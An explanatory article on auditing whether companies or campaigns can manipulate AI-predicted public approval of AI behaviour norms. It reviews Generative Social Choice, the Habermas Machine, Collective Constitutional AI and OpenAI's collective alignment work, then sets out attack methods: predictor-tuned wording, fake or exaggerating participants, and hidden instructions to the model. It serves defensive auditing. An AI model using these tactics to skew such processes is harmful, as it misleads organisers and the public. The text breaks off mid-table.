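# Testing whether interested parties can manipulate predicted public agreement on AI norms

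## How public input becomes a predicted consensus on an AI norm

Companies that build AI systems write rules for how those systems should behave, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or whether it may remember what a user told it last week. A proposed rule like this is a *norm*. Since 2023, a few companies and research groups have tried to draw norms from the public, or at least to check their own norms against what the public wants. Asking people about every draft takes time and money, and a language model can write hundreds of drafts in an afternoon, so several of these projects use a model to predict some of the responses. This model, called a *preference predictor*, uses what a person has already written or rated to estimate how much they would approve of a statement they have not seen.

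In the full process, people first submit opinions, ratings or votes. The preference predictor then estimates how much each participant would approve of a new statement. A formula called the *consensus rule* combines these estimates into one score. The simplest score is the *predicted approval*, the share of participants predicted to approve of the statement. The process adopts the norm only if the score reaches the *acceptance threshold*.

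A company that would profit from a lenient norm has an interest in the predicted consensus, and so does a campaign group that wants a strict one. Either could try to raise predicted approval for its preferred norm without changing real approval. It might look for phrasing that the predictor overrates, submit the same opinion many times, or register fake participants. An auditor has to find out whether these tactics would work. Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of such manipulation on a predictor of approval for AI norms, so most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as the models that score chatbot answers and the voting systems behind crowdsourced fact-checks. How far that evidence applies depends on the details of the predictor and the consensus rule, both of which differ between existing projects.

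### Predicting one person, drafting for a group

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It usually starts from a fixed list of options, like the candidates on a ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every statement that anyone could write on a topic as an option. Nobody can rate all of those, so the method uses two kinds of query to a language model. The utility of statement $\alpha$ to person $i$, written $u_i(\alpha)$, is how highly $i$ would rate it.

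- The discriminative query, $\text{DISC}(i, \alpha)$, returns $u_i(\alpha)$ for one person and one statement. This is the preference predictor.
- The generative query, $\text{GEN}(S, r)$, takes a group $S$ and a number $r$, and returns the statement whose $r$-th highest utility within the group is as large as possible.

The number $r$ sets how many people a statement has to appeal to. If $r$ equals the size of the group, the query finds the statement whose least enthusiastic reader likes it most. If $r = 1$, the statement only has to appeal strongly to one person.

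Suppose the organisers want to summarise the views of 100 people in five statements. The algorithm looks for the statement whose 20th-highest utility is greatest, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and repeats the process with the other 80. If both queries return perfect answers, the resulting slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Roughly, if at least a fifth of the participants would all rate some statement at or above a given level, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate that highly. Real models make mistakes, and *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee so that it weakens gradually as the mistakes grow.

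In practice, the generative query depends on the discriminative one. In the first pilot, the model drafted several candidate statements from different subsets of the participants. The predictor then estimated people's ratings of each candidate, and the one with the best predicted score went onto the slate. The predictor therefore both chose the statement and determined whom it represented.

That pilot took place in November 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, and dealt with an AI norm, how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents and produced five statements from their answers, including one that would let users choose whether a chatbot may remember their data. They showed the statements only to a new sample of 100 people, 93 of whom felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. A second pilot, in August 2024, used a newer model and dealt with abortion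 policy. In its second survey, 84 of the 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, the top two levels of a seven-level scale.

The figure of 84 of 100 comes from a survey that asked people how well a statement captured their own view. It isn't an approval rate, because there were several statements and different people could feel represented by different ones. For example, a slate can represent both sides of the abortion debate very well without containing any norm that both would accept.

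A separate test of the predictor is more useful to an auditor. Each of the 100 participants in the abortion survey had rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Fish and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model each person's written answers and four of the ratings, and had it predict the fifth. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. Where two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. This figure was still 83.3 percent when comparing two people's ratings of the same statement, so the predictions reflected more than each statement's popularity.

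GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may well do better. But the test would still be limited with a better model, because its five examples were ordinary texts that GPT-4o had written to be broadly appealing. A low average error on ordinary texts doesn't show how large the error can get on a text that somebody picked because the predictor overrates it.

Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for high-stakes uses. Participants would vote on the finished slate together with statements written by other participants. The process would adopt the slate only if none of those rival statements revealed an unrepresented group large and united enough to deserve a place on it.

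### An election with predicted voters

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a small group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The questions were about public policy, such as whether the voting age should drop to 16, so the study is evidence about the method and not about AI norms.

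Each member of a group, typically of five, writes a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model then drafts candidate statements, for example 32. A second model, the "personalized reward model", estimates how much the author of each opinion would agree with each draft. (A *reward model* is trained on human comparisons to score texts by how much people would prefer them; a personalized one predicts a particular person's preferences.) The system converts the estimates into a predicted ranking for each member and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. The draft that wins this simulated election goes to the group. Members critique it, and the system drafts, predicts and ranks again.

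The Schulze method has a property called independence of clones, which means that adding a close copy of a candidate does not split that candidate's vote. This property does not protect against near-identical opinions, because each opinion comes with its own ranking and every ranking counts.

In the experiments, the simulated election only produced a shortlist. Participants then ranked the shortlisted statements themselves, and the same voting rule chose the winner from their rankings. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators whom they had trained and promised a generous bonus, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. That figure reflects people's actual approval of statements that had passed through a predictor. A process that adopted the predicted winner without the human ranking would have no such check on any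 particular statement.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of their system to the high endorsement. They doubt that any model will ever predict preferences perfectly, and they find it hard to rule out systematic bias, for instance against people who write in non-standard English. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the predictions and let them correct the wrong ones.

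*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the evidence for minority influence on the winning statements is an average over many groups, so it does not guarantee that the minority in any single group will have influence.

*Habermolt* (2026), a successor system, gives each participant an AI agent that takes part on their behalf. The agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation, and an agent may submit its own candidate statement when an important position seems to be missing, so the organisers' model no longer writes all the candidate statements. The Schulze method again picks the winner.

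### A consensus rule on real votes

Anthropic, an AI company, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project built an alternative constitution from public votes in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The project did not use a preference predictor, but it is relevant here because it had a consensus rule and its result was used in training a working model.

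For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to mirror the population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants marked statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible entries, leaving 275 statements with an average of at most about 140 votes each.

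To score the statements, the software first sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted. It found two. The score of a statement $s$, its *group-aware consensus*, is the product over all groups $G$ of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 85 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. A statement that wins support from 99 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second scores 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, even though its overall support is 86 percent if the first group makes up two thirds of the participants. A rule like this one, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with one another, is called a *bridging rule*.

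Someone who wants to move the score can do more by shifting a given number of votes in a small group than in a large one, because the formula doesn't weight groups by size. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 85 percent of each group agrees, the score is 0.7225 with two groups and 0.614 with three. The software forms these groups from the votes, so the votes determine both how people are grouped and how much each group agrees.

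The cut-off was 0.723, which the statement with 85 percent in both groups would just miss. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then went down the list of public statements from the highest score until they also had 95 ideas. They chose this method to keep the two constitutions comparable and the training stable, so the figure doesn't reflect a view about how much agreement is enough. They acknowledge that there is no "true" reference point. The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, and a modest change in the votes could move a statement from one side of it to the other.

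Three people manually merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several participants had submitted it. They also rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Anthropic then trained one model on this public constitution and an otherwise identical model on its own constitution. The first model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics.

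### Testing a rule against choices people have already made

OpenAI started with a finished rulebook, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and wanted to know where the public disagreed with it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries looked at prompts on which reasonable people differ. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking.

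To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec's rules, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that receives the Spec and the same four answers and ranks the answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the Ranker about 80 percent of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

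The Ranker applies the Spec and does not predict individuals' preferences. It has no information about the participants, so it would return the same ranking whoever had taken part. The 80 percent figure describes how well the Spec, as one model interprets it, matches participants' choices. OpenAI notes that the interpretation depends on the underlying model and is probably influenced by earlier training on human preferences.

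OpenAI then used the Ranker to search for better rules. In the automated loop, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed a change to the Spec and ran the Ranker again with the revised text. The loop kept the proposal if the new rankings were closer to the crowd's. In a second, "human-first" loop, a researcher went through the data and wrote the proposals, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each one. This loop found preferences that the automated one missed, such as wanting the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI reviewed the proposals from both loops internally, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others.

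This is the closest published work to a predicted consensus on an AI norm. The loop rewards a rule when it reproduces people's choices among sample answers, but it does not test whether the same people would approve the rule if they read it. OpenAI did not ask the participants about the final proposals, which it lists as a limitation, and says that the ground truth would require going back to ask them. A vague rule and a precise one could yield the same rankings on the sample prompts, yet readers could respond to them very differently. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* names collective alignment as a feedback mechanism in which the company is still investing.

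The same data led to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of criteria that members of the public wrote or rated. After ranking the answers to a prompt, the original participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. On a question about universal basic income, for example, many wanted evidence from real trials. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. The full version keeps all of these criteria, including contradictory ones, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. A scoring rule adds up the criteria that an answer meets, and the total is used to predict how people will rank the answer.

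To test the predictions, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants, recruited 297 new ones, and had them rank three answers to each of up to 20 prompts from a pool of 140. Individual raters preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's averaged ranking, ordering about three pairs in four correctly (0.75 for the full version, 0.76 for the core).

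Part of the gap between 60 and 75 comes from disagreement among people, not from the criteria. No single score can match everyone, and averaging smooths the disagreement away. But averaging only helps with errors that point in different directions. If some quality of a text makes the predictor overrate it for nearly everyone, the errors don't cancel, and the average is wrong by as much as the individual estimates. Hitzig and colleagues see this danger in their own scores and warn that treating the score as a target could encourage long, checklist-style answers that satisfy the criteria only on the surface.

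The figures also depend on which texts are tested. On the four original answers, which the participants had seen before they wrote any criteria, agreement with the crowd's ordering was 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core. The two sets of answers differ too much for a clean comparison, but an auditor should recheck an accuracy figure before applying it to a different set of texts.

### Where an outsider can act

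A software company that wants a norm allowing chatbots to keep user data by default could try to influence the statement being judged, the opinions the predictor reads, or the list of participants.

The statement is the most exposed of these to manipulation when outsiders can write one, as they could in Collective Constitutional AI and as agents can in *Habermolt*. The company could draft a thousand versions of its norm, score them with a predictor and submit the highest-scoring one, which need not contain any text addressed to the model. Outsiders have less opportunity to do this when the organisers' own model drafts the statements. Some of the same distortion can still arise without an attacker, because choosing the best-scoring of many drafts tends to select one that the predictor overrates.

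The predictor in the Habermas Machine has only a paragraph of opinion from each participant to work from. People can write that paragraph to sway the result, or paste in one that a campaign has supplied. Systems in which AI agents speak for people have a similar weakness. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that deliberate on AI policy on behalf of the people they represent, with 746 human participants in the main study. Agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence on the resulting policy, so the outcome depended on how people briefed their agents as well as on what they wanted.

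All these consensus rules count entries and assume that each entry is a separate person. With 100 entries and five statements, the generative social choice algorithm must give a place on the slate to any 20 entries that express the same preference, even if fewer than 20 people submitted them. In a Habermas Machine group of five, one invented member has a fifth of the votes. The projects described here recruited through survey companies and crowdsourcing platforms, which are probably harder to infiltrate than an open sign-up page. Tessler and colleagues say that fair use of the machine depends on participants representing the target population and taking part in good faith. A process that anyone can join online would have to establish both conditions itself.

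## What an attack test measures and what counts as manipulation

To find out whether the software company could win approval for its data-retention norm, an auditor has to play the company's part and try. The auditor first writes down what security researchers call a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know about the predictor, how much they may spend and what kinds of input are allowed. Without a threat model, a failed attack is hard to interpret, since someone with more money or better access might have succeeded.

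### The attacker's goal and means

An attacker wants either to promote a norm or to block one. These tasks are symmetric under a simple share of approvals, but a bridging rule can make blocking easier. Suppose a process applied the group-aware rule from Collective Constitutional AI, with its cut-off of 0.723, to predicted approvals. A norm with 90 percent support in each of two groups scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). An opponent can block it by lowering predicted support in one group to 80 percent, which reduces the score to 0.72. A norm with 99 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other is harder to promote. Even unanimity in the first group would leave its score at 0.60, so its promoter has to raise predicted support in the second group to about 73 percent. An auditor who tests only promotion could miss the easier attack.

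The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between; for example, the attacker may have data that resemble the training data. White-box attacks assume a lot, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system handles the worst possible attacker. The categories depend on the attacker's knowledge, so they also apply to preference predictors. An auditor can test four levels of access: full access to the model, the ability to query it, published data only, and no access at all.

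Published data may help an attacker more than it seems to. Fish and colleagues released their participants' full responses and several of their prompts, and their predictor ran on a commercial model. Releasing this material was good scientific practice, and the pilot was already over. If a live process published the same material before its decision, anyone could build a close copy of the predictor and search privately for wordings it overrates.

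Taking part can also amount to query access. In *Habermolt*, a user can edit or withdraw a submission, and every edit makes the system aggregate again, so a patient user could keep editing a text and checking the new winner. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could learn to manipulate the Habermas Machine through repeated use, without a theoretical understanding of it.

The *search budget* is the number of queries, candidate texts, accounts or dollars that the attacker may use. These need separate limits, because scoring ten thousand texts takes only computing time, while registering fifty accounts may take fifty identities. Reporting results at several budgets helps show how fast the attack improves as the budget grows. A failed search never proves that a predictor is safe. According to NIST, the machine-learning methods in wide use have no security proofs like those in cryptography,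 and people mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

The last part of the threat model covers permitted inputs. Every text has to be readable, has to pass as an opinion somebody could sincerely hold, and must not address the model. An attacker may write "Any fair-minded person would want this", which is ordinary rhetoric aimed at a reader, but not "Rate this statement highly", which is an instruction to the model. Hidden instructions are a real danger, and Fish and colleagues say their process needs hardening against them before any high-stakes use. They are excluded here because they are a different problem and need different defences. A filter that strips out instructions would not remove a fluent, flattering description of a norm. Reviewers who don't know which texts came from the attacker can decide whether a borderline text is allowed.

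### When an attack has succeeded

Let $s$ be the original text of a norm and $D$ everything that participants have submitted. The attack replaces these with $s'$ and $D'$, although it may change only one of the two. Applied to predictions, the consensus rule gives a score $\hat{C}(s, D)$. The auditor also needs a *human reference panel*, a group of verified people recruited separately from the process who rate the same statements. Applied to their ratings, the same rule gives $C_H(s)$. If $\tau$ is the acceptance threshold, an attempt to promote a norm succeeds when

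$$\hat{C}(s, D) < \tau \le \hat{C}(s', D') \quad \text{and} \quad C_H(s') < \tau$$

An attempt to block a norm succeeds when the inequalities run the other way:

$$\hat{C}(s, D) \ge \tau > \hat{C}(s', D') \quad \text{and} \quad C_H(s') \ge \tau$$

In both cases the attack has to move the decision across the threshold, and the panel must not support the new decision.

In this example, a norm needs a predicted approval of 60 percent to be adopted, and its prediction is 54 percent. The company rewrites the norm, and the prediction rises to 66 percent. The attack has succeeded if only 53 percent of the panel approve of the new text. If 65 percent approve, the company has improved the text, and the process was right to adopt it. The prediction is 66 percent in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart without asking people.

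The *approval gap* is predicted approval minus the approval that real people give to the same text. In the successful attack it is 66 − 53 = 13 points. The auditor should also measure the gap on the original wording, because a bad predictor could overrate every norm by 13 points without anyone having manipulated it. If 52 percent of the panel approve of the original, its gap is 2 points, and the attack has added 11.

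To blame the wording, the auditor also has to check that the two texts express the same norm. If the company adds that users may delete their data at any time, it is proposing a different rule. Independent readers can apply both texts to sample conversations to check whether they require the same behaviour. In a blocking attack, an opponent may rewrite a popular norm so badly that real people reject it too. The predictor's low score is then accurate, so the panel should rate the original text as well.

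### Four ways to gain support

The approval gap can open up for two reasons, and it helps to separate them. Let $A(s')$ be the share of the genuine participants who really approve of the text. Under the simplest consensus rule, where the score is the predicted approval,

$$\hat{C}(s', D') - C_H(s') = \big[\hat{C}(s', D') - A(s')\big] + \big[A(s') - C_H(s')\big]$$

The first bracket contains the predictor's errors and the effect of fake participants. The second is the difference between the people who took part and the public they are supposed to represent.

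Suppose someone replaces "Models shall not retain user-provided information absent affirmative authorisation" with "A chatbot should forget what you tell it unless you say it may remember", and both predicted and real approval rise. This counts as honest redrafting even if the drafter used the predictor to choose among a thousand versions, because the test measures the effect of a text, not how the drafter found it.

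But using a predictor to select statements makes the effect hard to judge. Fish and colleagues drew random groups of four participants and had a model write consensus statements for each group. Judged by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member, a single draft beat all four members' own statements 61.1 percent of the time, and the best of four drafts did so 79.0 percent of the time. The participants never saw these drafts, so we cannot know how much of the improvement was real.

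**Open mobilisation of real supporters.** The climate protest group Extinction Rebellion tried to get thousands of people to take part in a Polis conversation on water. It asked supporters to share the link everywhere and gave them a message to post. The Polis developers do not object to this kind of turnout. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* states that "extremism isn't gaming the system" and calls a large turnout from one opinion camp extremely valuable, because organisers may know less about that camp than they think and its members may never have had a chance to respond to other people's opinions. The developers treat botnets and targeted attacks as a separate problem. Their page *Extremism* adds that groups with extreme opinions often turn out to agree with many other statements, and advises moderators not to remove opinions just because they seem extreme.

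US government advice on public comments makes a similar distinction. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, says it does not mean to imply that mass comments are a problem, even when an organiser supplies identical text. But comments submitted under the names of people who never wrote them can deceive the agency and harm the people named.

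The opposing worry is that, as Tessler and colleagues point out, groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of a process can dominate public consultations. In a separate statement attached to the ACUS recommendation, Randolph May, a senior fellow, endorses a warning against treating the number of comments as a plebiscite. An agency can avoid that mistake by reading the comments for their arguments, but a process that adopts norms by predicted approval can't, because it decides by the count.

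Both sides are right about different processes. Suppose 1,000 people take part, half of them approve of a norm, and a campaign brings in 300 more supporters. Approval rises from 50 to 61.5 percent, which crosses a 60 percent threshold. Every prediction may be correct and nobody has lied, yet a panel drawn from the public would still put approval near 50 percent. The attack meets the success criterion, and the whole gap is in the second bracket. Organisers are at fault if they present a count of volunteers as the view of the public. The remedy is to recruit or weight participants properly, and it would be a mistake to exclude the 300 supporters.

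A bridging rule reduces the problem. If the original 1,000 people form two equal groups, one with 80 percent support and the other with 20 percent, the group-aware score is 0.16. Adding the 300 supporters to the first group raises the score only to 0.175, if the software keeps the groups the same. The developers' position therefore seems correct for a map of opinion like the one Polis draws, but it is much weaker for a headcount.

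**Real supporters can exaggerate** how strongly they favour the norm or misreport what they think of the alternatives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically for models that learn from several people's comparisons. It shows that under one existing method, a single strategic person can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, that person disagrees with everyone else and gains a large influence on the outcome by claiming a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about.

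A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that guaranteeing this can greatly reduce the average benefit. With $k$ people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. As a compromise, they propose taking the median of people's estimated preferences, which limits the influence of any one extreme report and is approximately strategyproof under additional assumptions.

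These are worst-case theorems about training a model, so they don't show how often exaggeration would change a decision on an AI norm. The theorem about voting is reassuring about a direct vote on whether to adopt one fixed norm, because there are only two options and a supporter can do no better than to vote yes. Exaggeration can help when the process chooses among several drafts, or when a predictor infers approval from something else, such as a paragraph of opinion. Tessler and colleagues also note that adding up numerical scores may reward people who dramatically overstate their likes and dislikes, which is one argument for the rankings that the Habermas Machine uses.

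An auditor can test for exaggeration by asking volunteers to rate a norm sincerely and then write the opinion they think will help it most. If the exaggerated opinions raise the norm's predicted agreement above the threshold but the panel rejects the norm, this counts as manipulation, even though every participant is real. Paying real people to submit a supplied opinion they don't hold also counts as manipulation.

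**Invented supporters.** There is little doubt that inventing participants is manipulation, since each one misrepresents both an opinion and the existence of a person who holds it. The difficulty is detecting accounts that don't belong to distinct, eligible people.

In the last two cases the attacker gains by giving the process false information. A tuned wording is harder to classify because, although the predicted approval is false, the text may contain no false statement and its author may sincerely support the norm. The criterion therefore depends on what the panel thinks of the text, so the auditor doesn't have to prove what the author intended.

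### A judgement about the Habermas Machine

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels, a framework for deciding how much power to give a democratic process. The framework includes a "system card", a questionnaire about the quality of the process. Its questions on "robustness" cover strategic behaviour, manipulation, poor conditions such as low turnout, and false claims, including false claims that manipulation took place.

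The framework's example card for the Habermas Machine describes its robustness as "not fully tested". Rounds of critique might offer some protection, because participants can challenge a skewed statement. But a participant who states a very extreme opinion might have more influence than others, and people could misrepresent their views to skew the outcome. The machine is also susceptible to coordinated, biased input and has limited safeguards against attacks. Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the framework, also helped develop the machine. Tessler and colleagues likewise see a need for adversarial testing.

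The card is an informed judgement. Ovadya and colleagues did not run an experiment in which they submitted extreme or coordinated opinions and measured the effect. The same appendix contains a completed card for a UK citizens' assembly that is purely hypothetical. The assessment is a good guide to which attacks to try first, but it does not show how many coordinated opinions it would take to change a result.

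### Asking real people

In an attack test, a second model is a poor substitute for the panel. Two language models may share the same weaknesses, so a text that misleads the predictor could mislead the second model too. Boehmer and colleagues used a second model this way when they evaluated their method for writing representative statements, but acknowledged that asking users would be ideal.

The panel should come from the population that the process claims to represent, and the attacker should have no way to join it. An open online poll is unsuitable because people choose whether to take part. PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* cites Pew Research Center's warning that such samples may not resemble the wider population. Evaluators following *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, should report how many people they compared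 a model with, what qualifications those people had and how they were recruited. Qualifications don't matter when measuring public approval, but the number of people and the recruitment method are just as necessary to report.

Panel members should rate the texts blind. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared clinical chatbots, but its blinding procedure could be adapted. The evaluators saw transcripts labeled only with random codes and did not know the hypothesis, which system had produced each transcript, or that the transcripts came in matched pairs. In a test of norms, each panel member would see either the original or the attacked wording, assigned at random and mixed in with other norms. Someone who sees both versions may guess the purpose of the test or try to answer consistently.

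Panel size determines how small an effect the auditor can detect. If a share $p$ of a simple random sample of $n$ people approve, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50 percent approval, this gives about ±5 points for 400 people and ±3 points for 1,000. Real surveys have somewhat wider margins, partly because researchers weight the answers to match the population. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) lists a margin of ±3.8 points for a group of 1,050 people and ±6.4 points for a group of 370.

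If the panel's margin of error includes the threshold, the auditor should report the test as inconclusive. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard recommends choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which works out how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that a norm falls short when its real approval is 5 points below a threshold near 50 percent, the auditor needs about 780 people. For a shortfall of 3 points, the auditor needs about 2,200. Comparing two wordings also takes more people, because with 400 in each group the margin on the difference is about ±7 points. Bridging rules require a larger panel too, because it has to include enough people from each opinion group. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives an example in which the margin for a subgroup of 160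 people in a national poll is ±8 points.

The auditor should also decide in advance which texts the panel will rate and whose answers to exclude. Otherwise the auditor could try fifty attacks and report the one with the lowest human approval, which may be low by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends registering exclusion rules before a study and watching for signs of careless or duplicate answers, such as very fast completions and shared internet addresses. According to Fish and colleagues, a study by the developers of a forerunner to the Habermas Machine discarded a third of its participants for rating inconsistently. Dropping that many people makes the data cleaner, but the remaining participants may no longer represent the public.

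### Can a panel settle the matter?

A critic could say that the panel is no more trustworthy than the predictor. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) because it covers only one source of error. The others can be just as large. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the historical margin at ±6 to 7 points, compared with the ±3 pollsters usually report. If the panel's errors were that large, a result of 53 percent would barely settle whether a norm had missed a 60 percent threshold.

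Election pollsters have to guess who will vote, a problem that doesn't arise with a panel on norms. But voters usually know the candidates, whereas many panel members will never have thought about how long a chatbot should remember a conversation. Their answers could easily change from one week to the next, which the auditor can measure by asking some of them again.

Random assignment partly answers the objection. A panel with too many technology enthusiasts may overstate approval of both wordings by a similar amount, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that error. The finding that a new wording changed predicted approval by 12 points and real approval by 1 is therefore more reliable than the finding that real approval is 53 percent. The success criterion also depends on the level of real approval, so a result close to the threshold is less reliable than a large difference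 between wordings.

Framing is harder to deal with. Poll answers depend on how the question is worded, and people may approve of a chatbot that "remembers what matters to you" but reject one that "stores your conversations". If a company finds a phrase that sways people as much as it sways the predictor, the panel will support the new decision and the test will record an improvement. Two precautions are to show panel members examples of what the chatbot would do under the norm before they rate it, and to have separate groups rate several wordings with the same meaning. If approval clears the threshold under the company's wording but not under the others, the auditor can report that the result depends on the phrasing, but can't tell from the panel's ratings which phrasing is fair.

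## Wording that exploits the predictor's errors

A wording attack only works where a phrase affects predicted approval differently from real approval. Some phrases, such as slogans, raise predicted approval a lot and real approval hardly at all. Others change what a norm requires in a way that people notice but the prediction doesn't reflect. Making the predictor less sensitive to wording in general would therefore reduce the first kind of error but worsen the second.

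### Over-reaction to framing

The clearest measurement of over-reaction comes from simulated surveys, in which a language model receives a description of a person, called a persona, and answers questions as that person would. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used simulated respondents to repeat an experiment that political scientists had already run on people. In the original, participants read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated federal spending in five areas, while a control group rated the spending without a message.

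Bang and colleagues simulated 400 respondents for each of the four messages. Their basic personas gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Among real people, a message shifted attitudes to spending on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations of the control group's attitudes. The average shift was 0.64 for respondents simulated with Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and 0.45 for those simulated with Google's Gemma. Qwen's pattern of which messages affected which attitudes correlated at 0.85 with the human pattern, so its error was mainly in the size of the shifts.

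Bang and colleagues reduced the shift by giving each persona a level of political interest, a set of personal values and some fixed disagreements with the person's own party. The shift fell to between 0.39 and 0.48 on Qwen, depending on how they processed the answers, and to 0.31 on Gemma in the simplest version. Those effects are still at least three times the human one. Correcting the simulated answers to match real ones in the control group did not help, and the basic Qwen personas shifted by 0.69 after the correction. A predictor can therefore be accurate about a norm's original wording and still exaggerate the effect of changing it.

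As an illustration, suppose that 45 percent of people approve of the company's data-retention norm and that attitudes to it follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If a new framing shifts everyone's attitude by $d$ standard deviations, approval becomes

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.45) + d\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The measured shifts would then have these effects:

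| Who reacts to the framing | Shift (standard deviations) | Approval after the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 49% |
| Qwen, basic personas | 0.64 | 70% |
| Qwen, richer personas | 0.39 | 60% |
| Gemma, basic personas | 0.45 | 63% |
| Gemma, richer personas | 0.31 | 57% |

With a threshold of 60 percent, the same text fails with people but passes easily with the basic Qwen personas, whose approval is 21 points higher. The richer personas lower the prediction to about the threshold, which is an improvement but still a weak safeguard.

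A bridging rule wouldn't stop wording from exploiting the predictor's errors if the predictor over-reacts to that wording in every group. Suppose two groups each approve of a norm at 75 percent, which gives a group-aware score of 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75). A shift of 0.10 standard deviations in both groups raises the score to 0.61, and a shift of 0.64 raises it to 0.82, well above the 0.723 cut-off used in Collective Constitutional AI. It is not known whether real predictors over-react that evenly across groups.

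The messages in this experiment were news-style texts about public spending. A one-sentence norm has less room for framing, so the figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with the norm alone. They are more relevant to a process that lets proposers attach a rationale. Similar exaggeration has appeared in other experiments. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues that used GPT-4 to predict 476 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85) but were generally too large and needed scaling down.

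### Missing a change of meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for the opposite failure. Earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues suspected that this agreement depended on familiar sentences. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios, so that the text looked almost the same but had a different meaning. They then had 374 US participants rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both.

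| Change to the scenario | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
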